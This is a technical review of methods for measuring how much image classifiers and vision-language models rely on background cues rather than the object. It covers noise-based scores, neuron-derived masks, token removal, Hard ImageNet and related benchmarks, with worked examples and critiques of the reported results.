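Here n is a grid of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and "clip" keeps the results between 0 and 255, the valid range of brightness. The experiment used seven values of σ, from 30 to 210. With ten repeats per image, each network went through about 350,000 trials.

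If noise on the object hurts accuracy more than noise on the background, the network relies more on the object. The score for this is relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

In the formula, a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means noise on the object reduces accuracy more than noise on the background.

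Suppose a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. The average is 70%, so the smaller of ā and 1 − ā is 0.30, and

RFS = (0.80 − 0.60) / (2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.33

The denominator, 0.60, is the largest gap possible for a network whose two accuracies average 70%. If background-noise accuracy were 100%, the maximum, object-noise accuracy would have to be 40%, a gap of 60 points. The example network's gap is a third of that.

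Without the division, networks that tolerate noise well would score too low. A network with accuracies of 99% and 91% has a gap of only eight points, but the largest gap possible with an average of 95% is ten, so its RFS is 0.8. Its raw gap is smaller than the first network's, but its RFS is much higher, indicating that it relies much more on the object. The gap is also limited for networks that noise badly disrupts, because both accuracies are close to zero.

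Normalising also magnifies small differences when the accuracies are near 0% or 100%. A network with accuracies of 99.5% and 99.0% has an RFS of 0.33, the same as the network with the 20-point gap, although the difference is only about 27 of RIVAL10's 5,308 test images. RFS is therefore best read alongside the two accuracies.

### Equal noise and unequal regions

The comparison should add equal noise to both regions, but "equal" can mean two things. Moayeri and colleagues' main test adds noise of the same typical strength to every pixel, which corresponds to the L∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel. A test could instead equalise the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, which measures the total disturbance to the region.

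If an object fills 10% of the picture, the background has nine times as many pixels. Noise of equal strength per pixel then has an L2 norm three times as large on the background as on the object. This makes the network look more reliant on backgrounds when objects are small and less reliant when objects are large. Equalising the L2 norm has the opposite effect, because the small object gets noise three times as strong on each pixel.

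Moayeri and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight levels of L2 noise and found nearly the same trends among networks. Differences between classes shrank slightly, so object size may have contributed a little to those differences.

### What RIVAL10 found in 2022

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, much lower than ordinary ResNets. This was the most surprising result, because researchers had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easily fooled by altered images, so training against such alterations might have been expected to reduce that reliance. The strength of the alterations in training made little difference. These networks had also done badly on grey backgrounds, so the results of the two tests are consistent.

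SimCLR had the next lowest RFS. CLIP, which learns by matching images to text, also scored low in both its ResNet and transformer versions. Among transformers trained on labelled images, those trained on a larger collection scored higher than the DeiT family, which used only the standard ImageNet collection and compensated by heavily altering the training images.

Moayeri and colleagues also found that as the noise got stronger, RFS rose for transformers but stayed about the same for ResNets. At low noise, transformers sometimes scored below ResNets, so ranking the two types at a single noise level could be misleading.

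The results also varied by class. For ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object. RIVAL10 has only ten very different classes, so it can't show whether the same networks would rely on backgrounds more or less in a harder task. Moayeri and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible.

### Marking core and spurious regions with neurons

RIVAL10 treats the whole object as one region and everything else as another. Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* marks smaller regions and labels each as core or spurious. Outlining every region by hand would take too long, so Singla and Feizi used the neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to find them. They chose this kind of network because its neurons often respond to patterns that people can recognise.

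For each class, they ranked the 2,048 neurons in the next-to-last layer by their contribution to predicting that class. A neuron's contribution is its average activation on images that the network assigns to the class, multiplied by the weight connecting it to the class. Paid annotators then looked at the five images that most activated each of the top five neurons, with heatmaps showing where the neuron responded. The annotators voted on whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Anything outside the main object counted as spurious.

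Annotators reviewed the top five neurons in each of 232 classes and judged 160 of the 1,160 to be spurious, including all five for space bar, miniskirt and seat belt. Each neuron's heatmaps then served as masks for the 65 training images in the class that activated it most. In a separate check, annotators agreed that the heatmaps consistently highlighted the same pattern for 152 of the 160 spurious neurons.

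The masks let researchers add noise to one feature at a time. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of drake (male duck) images. Adding noise to any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any one core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

The network probably relies on water to recognise drakes, but the comparison understates how much it uses the bird, because noise on the head leaves the rest of the drake clear. Heatmaps are also blurry, so a mask meant for the water can cover part of the duck. The method can also miss cues, since it considers only five neurons per class and cannot find cues without a location, such as a person's gender.

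Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the masks to all 1,000 classes. To handle the overlap, they combined the core masks for each image, enlarged the result, and counted everything outside it as spurious. Their score has the same formula as RFS but uses core regions instead of whole objects.

In the larger dataset, the same neuron can be spurious for some labels and core for others. One that seems to detect mountains is spurious for Alpine ibex, marmot and ski, but core for volcano and valley.

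Across 42 networks, adversarial training lowered the average score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, in line with the results on RIVAL10. Transformers averaged 0.23 and convolutional networks 0.41, which seems to contradict the good performance of transformers on RIVAL10. But Singla and colleagues used a single noise level, equivalent to a σ of about 64 on RIVAL10's scale, which is near the bottom of RIVAL10's range, where transformers also sometimes scored below ResNets. The masks may also favour convolutional networks, since they come from a convolutional network's neurons.

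### Training with the masks

Singla and colleagues also used the masks for training. Their method, core risk minimisation, changes ordinary training by adding random noise z outside the core region, which a mask cᵢ marks on each image:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ + z ⊙ (1 − cᵢ), yᵢ)

If the mask covers the whole image, the noise disappears and the formula reduces to ERM. Such a mask is useful when the core features are unknown or hidden. For instance, a flame is not part of a matchstick, but it is good evidence of a matchstick when its glare hides the stick.

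The researchers added noise to only some of the training batches. They also tried saliency regularisation, which penalises a network if small changes outside the core region would affect its error. The table gives results for a ResNet-50, averaged over four runs.

| Training | Ordinary images | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% | 0.624 |
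| Noise outside the core | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% | 0.692 |
| Saliency regularisation | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% | 0.633 |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% | 0.759 |

With both techniques, accuracy under noise outside the core rose by 11.84 points without falling on ordinary images. But the training noise was of the same kind as the test noise, so the network may have learned only to ignore noisy regions. Saliency regularisation, which adds no noise in training, raised the same accuracy by only 2.35 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. A test with swapped backgrounds would give better evidence of whether the network had stopped relying on spurious features.

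### Comparing saliency maps with the object

A saliency map scores each pixel by how much it seems to have influenced a prediction. GradCAM, a popular way to make one, combines the activations in a late layer of the network with their estimated effect on the chosen class. To measure how well the map matches the object, researchers can keep the pixels that score above a threshold and calculate their intersection over union (IoU) with the object mask. IoU is the area the map and mask share divided by the total area they cover. If the mask covers 100 pixels, the map covers 80, and they share 60, the IoU is 60 / 120 = 0.5.

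A low IoU isn't always a sign of a spurious cue. A network that recognises dogs by their faces would score poorly, because its map would leave out most of the dog.

On RIVAL10, average IoU was similar for networks with very different RFS. Moayeri and colleagues tried five measures of alignment, but these ranked the networks inconsistently. Adversarially trained ResNets had high alignment, even though background noise hurt them much more than their general tolerance of noise would suggest. Either the saliency maps missed some of what these networks used, or the noise harmed them in some other way.

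Saliency maps were more useful for finding suspicious cases. When Moayeri and colleagues ranked images by how poorly the map matched the object, the worst included ships where the map highlighted water and birds where it highlighted twigs or a feeder. The noise tests also gave low scores for these two classes, possibly because the classifiers relied on those surroundings.

More generally, a saliency map can look convincing without showing what a network uses. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and others in which some methods produced plausible maps even for networks with random weights, which have learned no cues for a map to reveal.

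Erasing the highlighted pixels can test a saliency map, but missingness bias can make the test unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran this test on LIME, which finds important regions by masking them. On an ordinary ResNet-50, erasing the regions LIME picked changed the predictions about as quickly as erasing random ones.

### Dropping tokens

Vision transformers let a researcher erase part of a picture without painting anything in its place. A typical one divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The network can process fewer tokens than usual, so the researcher can delete those for the erased patches. A convolutional network needs a complete picture, so erased pixels have to be replaced with something.

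Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer's prediction often stayed the same after large parts of the image were removed in this way. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Retraining with missing tokens made little difference, which suggests that missing tokens had not distorted the original network's predictions much.

Kang and colleagues turned token removal into a measure of spurious reliance. They deleted one token at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They then compared tokens inside and outside the object's bounding box using two ratios:

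M-TSI = largest drop outside the box / largest drop inside

A-TSI = average drop outside the box / average drop inside

TSI stands for token spuriosity index. A value above 1 means that, by that measure, the tokens outside the box mattered more.

The researchers used ImageNet's validation images to test three transformers that had the same architecture but were trained differently. They left out 11,221 images whose boxes filled nearly the whole picture. On the 26,317 images that all three networks classified correctly, average M-TSI was 0.64 for a network trained on labels, 0.68 for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and 0.35 for DINO, which learns from unlabelled images by matching the outputs of a second network. The order was the same for A-TSI. Since only the training differed, it must account for DINO's lower scores. However, M-TSI varied widely from image to image,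 with standard deviations about as large as the averages or larger.

High values often coincided with recognisable problems. In some pictures, for example, the most influential token lay on a watermark. On the images that all three networks classified correctly, the label-trained network had its highest class average M-TSI, 4.99, on space bar, one of the classes with only spurious neurons in *Salient ImageNet*. Puck and ping-pong ball came next, and in pictures of these the object may fill a single token.

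The ratios also have a weakness with small objects. For the label-trained network, average M-TSI on correctly classified images fell from 0.88 for the smallest boxes to 0.51 for the largest, while A-TSI rose from 0.37 to 0.64. Kang and colleagues conclude that M-TSI is better at detecting spurious cues around small objects. But the maximum over 190 tokens tends to exceed the maximum over six even if location has no effect, so some of the difference may come from the unequal token counts.

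Kang and colleagues also compared token removal with other measurements. TSI scores calculated from GradCAM maps correlated weakly with the token-removal scores for M-TSI (0.10 to 0.33) and hardly at all for A-TSI (−0.01 to 0.08). Removing the 20 most influential tokens lowered the label-trained network's confidence by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11 for the 20 that GradCAM ranked highest. That comparison favours token influence because they define it by removing tokens.

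Token removal agreed better with the noise test. On 4,375 images with masks from *Salient ImageNet*, the two agreed on whether core or non-core regions mattered more in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases, depending on the network and the index. The lower figure is not impressive, because two unrelated tests that each flagged a quarter of the images would agree on 62.5% of them.

Deleting tokens one at a time also works better for small cues than for large ones. A watermark that fits in one patch disappears with its token, but grass may fill a hundred patches, and if one is deleted, the other 99 still suggest a cow. A classifier could therefore rely heavily on the pasture and still get a low score. Deleting all the background tokens at once would avoid this, but it would also remove any legitimate help the scene provides.

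## Hard ImageNet: fifteen classes with very strong cues

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) collects fifteen ImageNet classes in which context predicts the label so well that a classifier may hardly need the object. For example, people seldom photograph snorkels away from water or skis away from snow. Each image comes with a mask that marks the object, for use in the erasing, noise and saliency tests. The dataset is unrelated to ImageNet-Hard, for which Taesiri and others collected images that classifiers still got wrong after zooming.

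### One network chose the classes

The classes come from the annotations behind *Salient ImageNet*, for which people labeled one network's top five neurons for each ImageNet class as core or spurious. They labeled 4,370 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs core. At least one neuron was spurious in 342 classes, but all five were spurious in only fifteen: dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel.

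That network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and on RIVAL10 such networks had relied on backgrounds more than any other type did. It may have lacked core features that other networks learn. The cut-off at five neurons is also arbitrary, since the sixth might have responded to the skis. The rule also leaves out a class with four strong spurious neurons and one weak core neuron. The best evidence for the selection is that quite different networks also relied less on the object in these classes than in others.

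### Outlining the objects

*Salient ImageNet* builds its core masks from core neurons, and these classes had none, so Moayeri and colleagues paid online workers to outline the objects by hand. The workers outlined objects in 19,097 training images and 750 validation images, following ImageNet's split. To qualify, a worker had to outline one image from each class and reach an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.65 with the reference mask.

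To check the workers' masks, the researchers also mixed in images for which they already had masks, at a rate of 10% for validation and 5% for training. The average IoU on these images was 0.76. The researchers removed workers who did very badly and had others redo their images.

Five workers outlined the object in each validation image, and a majority vote decided which pixels went into the final mask. Most outlines closely matched that mask, but a few barely overlapped with it, so the vote seems to have corrected some outright mistakes. The training masks were not made this way and are probably noisier.

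### Naming an object that is no longer there

Moayeri and colleagues erased the objects in three ways: painting the object grey, which leaves its silhouette; painting its whole bounding box grey; or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of background. They tested a small DeiT, a vision transformer, with no training beyond ImageNet. With each method, the model still picked the original label out of 1,000 for more than half of the pictures. The rate was several times lower on RIVAL20, which consists of RIVAL10's photographs with the 20 original ImageNet labels.

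Hard ImageNet reports the same pattern in four other networks, the transformers Swin and ConViT and the convolutional networks DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. The table gives accuracy on intact pictures and on pictures with background pasted over the object.

| Network | Hard ImageNet, intact | Hard ImageNet, object covered | RIVAL20, intact | RIVAL20, object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 80.6% | 59.3% | 87.0% | 18.5% |
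| ConViT | 79.9% | 55.9% | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 57.7% | 29.7% | 78.7% | 2.7% |
| VGG-16 | 71.8% | 42.9% | 76.7% | 3.4% |

These networks chose among the same 1,000 labels on both datasets, so guessing doesn't explain the difference. But some labels share more scenery than others. RIVAL20 has separate labels for Labradors and golden retrievers, and once the dog is removed, a lawn fits either of them and most of ImageNet's other dog breeds, while very few labels fit a ski slope. The low scores on RIVAL20 may partly reflect this ambiguity, even if the networks rely heavily on lawns as a cue.

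A more basic problem is that a classifier has to choose one of its labels. If the picture shows a skier on a slope with the skis painted out, "ski" may be the best label on the list, and a person who had to choose from the list might choose it too. Moayeri and colleagues recognized this objection and also measured the networks' confidence in the original label, which gave much the same result. Measuring confidence doesn't really solve the problem, because a classifier's confidences must add up to 100% across its labels.

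The erasing test shows that context is enough for a classifier to predict the class, but not that changing the context while keeping the object would change the prediction.

### Noise and saliency

The noise test comes closer to measuring reliance, because one version adds noise only to the background. On Hard ImageNet, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) was often negative, meaning that noise on the background lowered accuracy more than noise on the object. RFS ranged from −0.53 to −0.01 for the four networks in the table, compared with 0.31 to 0.80 on RIVAL20.

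Some of this is due to object size, since equal noise per pixel lowers RFS when objects are small. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal L2 noise, which instead raises RFS when objects are small. At low levels of this noise, networks with a retrained final layer scored similarly on both datasets. At higher levels, they again scored lower on Hard ImageNet despite the opposite bias. This is fairly good evidence that the effect of object size on the noise calculation does not fully explain the lower scores.

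The saliency maps also overlapped less with the objects than they did on RIVAL10. With the final layer retrained, the average IoU was 20.9% for DeiT and 18.4% for a ResNet-50. In the worst cases, the maps highlighted the gymnast instead of the beam, the dogs instead of the sled, or the keys instead of the space bar.

The averages are harder to interpret, because blur in a map lowers the IoU more when the object is small. Suppose a map covers the whole object plus a rim equal to 10% of the picture. If the object fills 40% of the picture, the IoU is 40/50 = 0.8. If it fills 5%, the IoU is 5/15 = 0.33, although the network has found the object equally well.

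### Trying to repair the networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tried to reduce the models' reliance on the cues. They kept the features of a DeiT and a ResNet-50 fixed and trained a new final layer to choose among the fifteen classes. Random guessing would score 6.7% on this task. They compared ordinary training (ERM) with two other methods. Core risk minimisation (CoRM) adds noise outside the object during training. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the final layer on data in which cue and label are balanced. For DFR, they took the 100 training images with the strongest cues and the 100 with the weakest from each class.

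The table gives accuracy on intact pictures and after each of the three kinds of erasure. Lower accuracy after erasure is better. RFS is measured at the weaker of two noise levels.

| Network and training | Intact | Object grey | Box grey | Background over box | RFS | Saliency IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, ERM | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% | −0.19 | 20.9% |
| DeiT, CoRM | 96.4% | 81.0% | 78.7% | 80.8% | 0.02 | 21.6% |
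| DeiT, DFR | 96.7% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 77.9% | −0.20 | 21.6% |
| DeiT, both | 96.5% | 82.4% | 77.0% | 77.8% | −0.10 | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% | −0.18 | 18.4% |
| ResNet-50, CoRM | 92.9% | 76.2% | 69.1% | 68.3% | −0.08 | 20.4% |
| ResNet-50, DFR | 94.4% | 73.5% | 67.5% | 66.7% | −0.27 | 18.4% |
| ResNet-50, both | 91.3% | 72.6% | 63.6% | 63.9% | −0.23 | 20.4% |

With 750 images, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for a score near 80%, from √(0.8 × 0.2 / 750), and 1.7 for a score near 70%. Differences between rows may be somewhat more certain than these errors imply, because every version classified the same images.

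By that measure, DFR improved DeiT modestly, lowering all three scores on erased pictures by about three points. CoRM lowered DeiT's score by 3.2 points when the object was grey, but by only 1.7 for the grey box and 0.4 for the pasted background. On the ResNet-50, CoRM changed each score on erased pictures by less than a point, and two of the three changes were in the wrong direction. DFR lowered the ResNet-50's scores by 2.4, 1.9 and 0.7 points, and only the first drop is clearly larger than the standard error.

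Combining the methods did not help DeiT. Its score with the object greyed out was worse than with either method alone, and its scores on the other two tests were within one image of DFR's. For the ResNet-50, the combination reduced accuracy on the three tests by 3.4 to 5.8 points, the largest reductions in the table, but accuracy on intact pictures also fell by 2.9 points. The drop from intact pictures to pictures with a grey object therefore barely changed, from 18.3 points before the repair to 18.7 after it, and the drop for the pasted background went from 26.9 to 27.4. The drop grew noticeably only for the grey box, from 24.9 to 27.7. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a general loss of accuracy.

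The paper's claim that the methods improve every metric doesn't match these results. DFR and the combination both made the ResNet's RFS worse. CoRM improved RFS for both networks, but here too the training noise resembles the test noise.

Even the best-repaired network classified almost two-thirds of the pictures as the missing object. The experiment changed only the last layer, so it doesn't show whether training a whole network with the masks would do better.

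### What a background gives away

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, measured how much information the backgrounds contain. They trained separate copies of ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, on different parts of the Hard ImageNet pictures, using the hand-drawn masks. They also collected two test sets. Long-Tail has 226 pictures with unusual combinations of object and background, such as a volleyball on snow, and Constant has 99 pictures with nearly uniform backgrounds.

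| What the network saw | Original test set | Long-Tail | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 97.3% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Crop around the object | 97.6% | 87.1% | 94.6% |
| Background, object masked along its outline | 95.0% | 78.9% | 67.9% |
| Background, whole box masked | 91.8% | 56.6% | 24.2% |

A network trained on images with the inside of the object's bounding box hidden classified 91.8% of the original test images correctly, only 5.5 percentage points less than a network trained on the full images. Ordinary accuracy on Hard ImageNet is therefore almost useless for telling whether a classifier recognises the objects.

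The last two rows show how much a silhouette can help identify an object. On the original pictures, the score was only about three points higher with an outline-shaped mask than with a box, but on Constant it was 44 points higher. A box also hides more scenery than an outline does, but a plain background has little scenery to hide, so most of the 44 points must come from shape. In Moayeri and colleagues' own experiment, the networks also scored 4 to 7 points higher when the grey patch followed the object's outline than when it filled the box. Because a box hides the object's shape, it is the better test of context alone.

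Janouskova and colleagues consider the hand-drawn masks coarse. When they used outlines from Segment Anything, an automatic segmentation model, accuracy on the masked pictures rose from 95.0% to 97.8%, perhaps because a sharper silhouette is easier to recognise.

Between the original test and Long-Tail, the whole-picture network lost 16 points and the network trained on crops lost 10.5. The crops show little of the background, so the objects in Long-Tail must be harder to recognise in their own right. Reliance on context can account for only about a third of the whole-picture network's loss.

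Janouskova and colleagues also tested vision-language models without any training on Hard ImageNet. In the table, "object masked" means masked along an automatic outline.

| Model | Original test set | Original, object masked | Long-Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 86.5% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| CLIP, large size | 92.9% | 90.4% | 89.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 95.3% | 93.5% | 96.2% |

Of the three models, SigLIP2 lost the least accuracy when the object was erased, and it was the only one that did no worse on unusual backgrounds. A smaller drop on erased pictures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies more on the surroundings, because a capable model can be good both at guessing a missing object from its surroundings and at recognising the object when the surroundings are odd.

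### Is the keyboard a cue?

Snow is a cue for skis but not part of what makes the label true, since a ski hanging on a wall is still a ski. The same is true of ice around a puck or branches around a howler monkey. The distinction is less clear for other classes. A space bar is part of a keyboard, and without the other keys it is just a strip of plastic. A dog sled without dogs looks like any other sled. A baseball player is a person in a role, and the field and bat are much of the evidence for that role.

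*Salient ImageNet* counts everything outside the main object as spurious. This rule is easy to apply, but it is arbitrary in cases like the space bar, where the keyboard is both the strongest cue and what defines the object.

The headline figures average over all fifteen classes, so they mix sensible inferences with unreliable associations. If a network labels a keyboard "space bar" when a grey strip replaces the bar, the label is a sensible inference from the rest of the keyboard. Labeling a snowy slope "ski" when there are no skis relies on an association that will sometimes fail. A buyer who wants to know whether a classifier confuses snow with skis would learn more from the results on the ski pictures alone.

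### Small, off-centre and cropped out

Moayeri and colleagues also found that the objects in these classes fill much less of the picture than RIVAL10's objects do and are often far from the centre. A puck is small, a ski is so long and thin that any square crop around it is mostly snow, and a snorkel appears with a much larger swimmer.

The standard way of preparing ImageNet pictures for testing makes this worse. It shrinks each picture and keeps only the central square, which usually makes the object larger relative to its surroundings. The crop never removed more than a quarter of an object in RIVAL10, but in Hard ImageNet it often removed far more, and sometimes the whole object. When the whole object is missing, a network can classify the picture correctly only by using context, and erasing the object or adding noise to it changes nothing. Such pictures raise the accuracy on erased pictures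 and lower RFS, whatever the network has learned about the object.

Moayeri and colleagues conclude that small, off-centre objects lead networks to favour spurious cues. That is plausible, but a comparison of two datasets with different objects, scenery and labels can't prove it. Howler monkeys and baseball players are exceptions in their own data. Both are relatively large and central, and the researchers suspect that the cues in these classes, foliage and uniform grass, are very easy to recognise.

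Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) looked for the pattern across all of ImageNet in *Corner Cases*. They used bounding boxes to score each class by how large and how central its objects are. Two Hard ImageNet classes had the lowest scores, volleyball for centring and balance beam for size. They then erased the objects, filled the holes with generated scenery and measured how often a ConvNeXt still predicted the class. It did so more often for classes with small, off-centre objects, but the correlation was weak.

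### Varying size and position: Hard-Spurious-ImageNet

Fatima and colleagues built Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to test the effects of object size and position directly. They cut out the contents of each object's bounding box, resized them to fill 1/16, 9/64 or 1/4 of the picture, and pasted them in the centre or the top right corner. The background was either the object's own picture with the hole filled in, or another picture treated the same way. The table gives accuracy for a ConvNeXt and a ResNet-50, which score 85.9% and 80.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

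| Network and object size | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| ConvNeXt, 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt, 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50, 1/16 | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50, 9/64 | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
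| ResNet-50, 1/4 | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |

Changing the background lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by 12.4 points when a central object filled a quarter of the picture, and by 39.5 points when it filled a sixteenth. Moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy by between 3 and 10 points, so size mattered much more than position. A benchmark of small objects will therefore show strong dependence on context even in a network that handles background changes fairly well when the object is large.

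The cut-out includes any scenery inside the box, which may weaken the effect. When Fatima and colleagues cut along automatic outlines instead, ConvNeXt's score for the largest central objects fell by 12 points on the objects' own backgrounds and by 24.5 points on random ones. They attribute the drops to inaccurate outlines, especially of thin objects such as insects. But inaccurate outlines alone should lower the score by roughly similar amounts on both backgrounds, so the larger drop on random ones suggests that the scenery inside the box had been helping ConvNeXt classify the objects.

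A second version of the dataset places nine dog breeds and a box turtle on ten backgrounds with very strong cues, including those from the snorkel and volleyball classes. At the largest object size, ConvNeXt recognised 45.4% of the animals in the centre of the image and 17.0% of those in a corner. Accuracy was about 80% when the same animals appeared on their own backgrounds, so the animals themselves were not unusually difficult to recognise.

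Small objects also lose detail when they are shrunk, but further training suggests that they can still be recognised at a sixteenth of the picture. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of size, place and background, a ResNet-50 scored 54.5% on the smallest objects in the corner of a random background, up from 6.8%. It scored 62.3% on the smallest central objects with their own backgrounds. The original network had not learned to use the detail that remained. Some of the gain may come from learning to look for a pasted rectangle, which wouldn't help with real photographs.

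Other training methods added little. When 80% of the training pictures were easy, ERM reached 57.6% on the hardest combinations and DFR 59.8%, but DFR did worse on the easy ones, and both averaged 66%. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the pictures that a first network got wrong, averaged 53.5%. Altering images more heavily during ImageNet training, a common way to make networks more robust, raised accuracy from 38.6% to 49.1% on small central objects with their own backgrounds, but lowered it from 46.6% to 36.4% on large objects in the corner of a random background.

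Cropping closely around the object does not fully solve the size problem either. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a study of new bounding boxes for ImageNet, tested classifiers on 96,051 tight crops that averaged 33% of the picture. Widening each crop as far as possible without touching another object raised accuracy by about ten points. ImageNet classifiers learn from whole pictures, so tight crops differ from their training images as well as lacking context.

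### Asking a model whether the object is there

Unlike the fifteen-way classifiers, a model that answers questions can say that an object is absent. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) used Hard ImageNet in *SpurLens* to test models that take a picture and a written question. They deleted the image tokens for the object and asked whether the object was in the picture. On pictures with strong cues, Qwen2-VL answered "yes" 50.2% of the time, LLaVA-1.6 45.7% and Llama-3.2 31.5%.

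Here "yes" is wrong, which makes this a fairer test than forcing a choice among labels. But the same models also said "yes" to 20% to 37% of the pictures with weak cues. The rate was 11 to 13 points higher with strong cues, and this difference is a better estimate of the cue's contribution than the full 50%. The other "yes" answers may come from other context, from the object's outline in the pattern of missing tokens, or from the strangeness of a picture with a hole in it.

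Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether models recognised objects that were present. They had GPT-4 suggest likely cues for each class, then used an object detector to find the 50 pictures in which each cue was most evident and the 50 in which it was least evident. They kept the cue with the largest effect. All five models recognised objects less often without the cue.

| Model | With the cue | Without the cue | Difference |
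|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 99.3% | 93.4% | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 82.4% | 12.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 96.0% | 82.8% | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.2 | 93.1% | 78.1% | 15.0 |

Picking the largest of many differences overstates the typical difference, since some will be large by chance. Hosseini and colleagues concluded from a comparison with random rankings that the effects were real, but they warn against using the figures to rank models. The objects may also be smaller or partly hidden in the pictures without a cue, a confound that affects all of Hard ImageNet.

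Changing the question did little to close the gap. Hosseini and colleagues tried taking a vote over several wordings, telling the model to ignore misleading backgrounds, asking it to describe the image first, and naming the likely cues. The largest improvement for any model came in a separate run with Llama-3.2, where the warning about backgrounds reduced the gap from 10.4 points to 8.6. Asking for a description first more than doubled Qwen2-VL's gap, from 6.2 points to 12.9. Hosseini and colleagues also trained simple classifiers directly on the output of a vision encoder, the component that turns the picture into numbers, and these had an average gap of about 6 points. At least some of the dependence on context therefore arises before the model processes any words, so rewording the question can't remove that part.

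## Unedited photographs ranked or collected by cue

Some researchers avoid editing pictures because the edits can themselves cause errors. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, add that accurate masks are laborious to draw. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, object in particular to adding noise, because the same noise is a harder test for networks that didn't see noisy pictures during training.

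Neuhaus and colleagues collected unedited photographs that show a cue without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. Wang and colleagues sorted unedited ImageNet photographs by the strength of the cue, which let them compare otters in water with otters on land.

### Finding cues that work alone

Neuhaus and colleagues searched an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for cues strong enough to produce a class label when the object is absent. Singla and Feizi had used the same type of network for *Salient ImageNet*. The network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations in its next-to-last layer and predicts the class with the highest score.

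Singla and Feizi had examined neurons one at a time. Neuhaus and colleagues instead applied principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data varies most, to the weighted activations for one class's training pictures. Each component is a combination of neurons, and the score for class k on image x becomes

f_k(x) = constant + Σ α_l(x)

where α_l(x) is the amount that component l adds. One of the hummingbird components picks out bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures.

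To see what a component responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey image and altered it to raise α_l. For the feeder component, this produced a feeder and no bird. They did the same for the 128 most variable components in each class and kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. One researcher then reviewed these in all 1,000 classes, at about 45 seconds per class. A component counted as spurious only if the generated image, the training pictures that activated it most and their heatmaps all indicated that it responded to something other than the object. After a second person checked the list, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

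To build the Spurious ImageNet dataset, Neuhaus and colleagues took 100 of these features, each from a different class, and searched OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs, for pictures with high values of α_l. A picture qualified if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers assigned it to the class and two people agreed that it showed the cue but not the object. The dataset has 75 of these pictures for each class.

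Some of the classifiers' errors on such pictures are as excusable as labelling an empty ski slope "ski". ImageNet's 1,000 labels don't include "flag", so "flagpole" is a reasonable answer for a flag without a pole. Others are plain mistakes, such as when all four classifiers labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the labels.

### Scoring by rank

The score for each class is the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the classifier's confidence separates ImageNet's test photographs of the class from the cue-only pictures. It equals the share of pairs, one picture from each set, in which the classifier gives the class a higher probability for the ImageNet photograph than for the cue-only picture.

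Suppose a classifier assigns "hummingbird" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40 to four photographs of hummingbirds, and 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10 to three photographs of feeders. The first two birds outrank all three feeders, the third outranks two and the last outranks one. The bird ranks higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A classifier that ignores the cue should score close to 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

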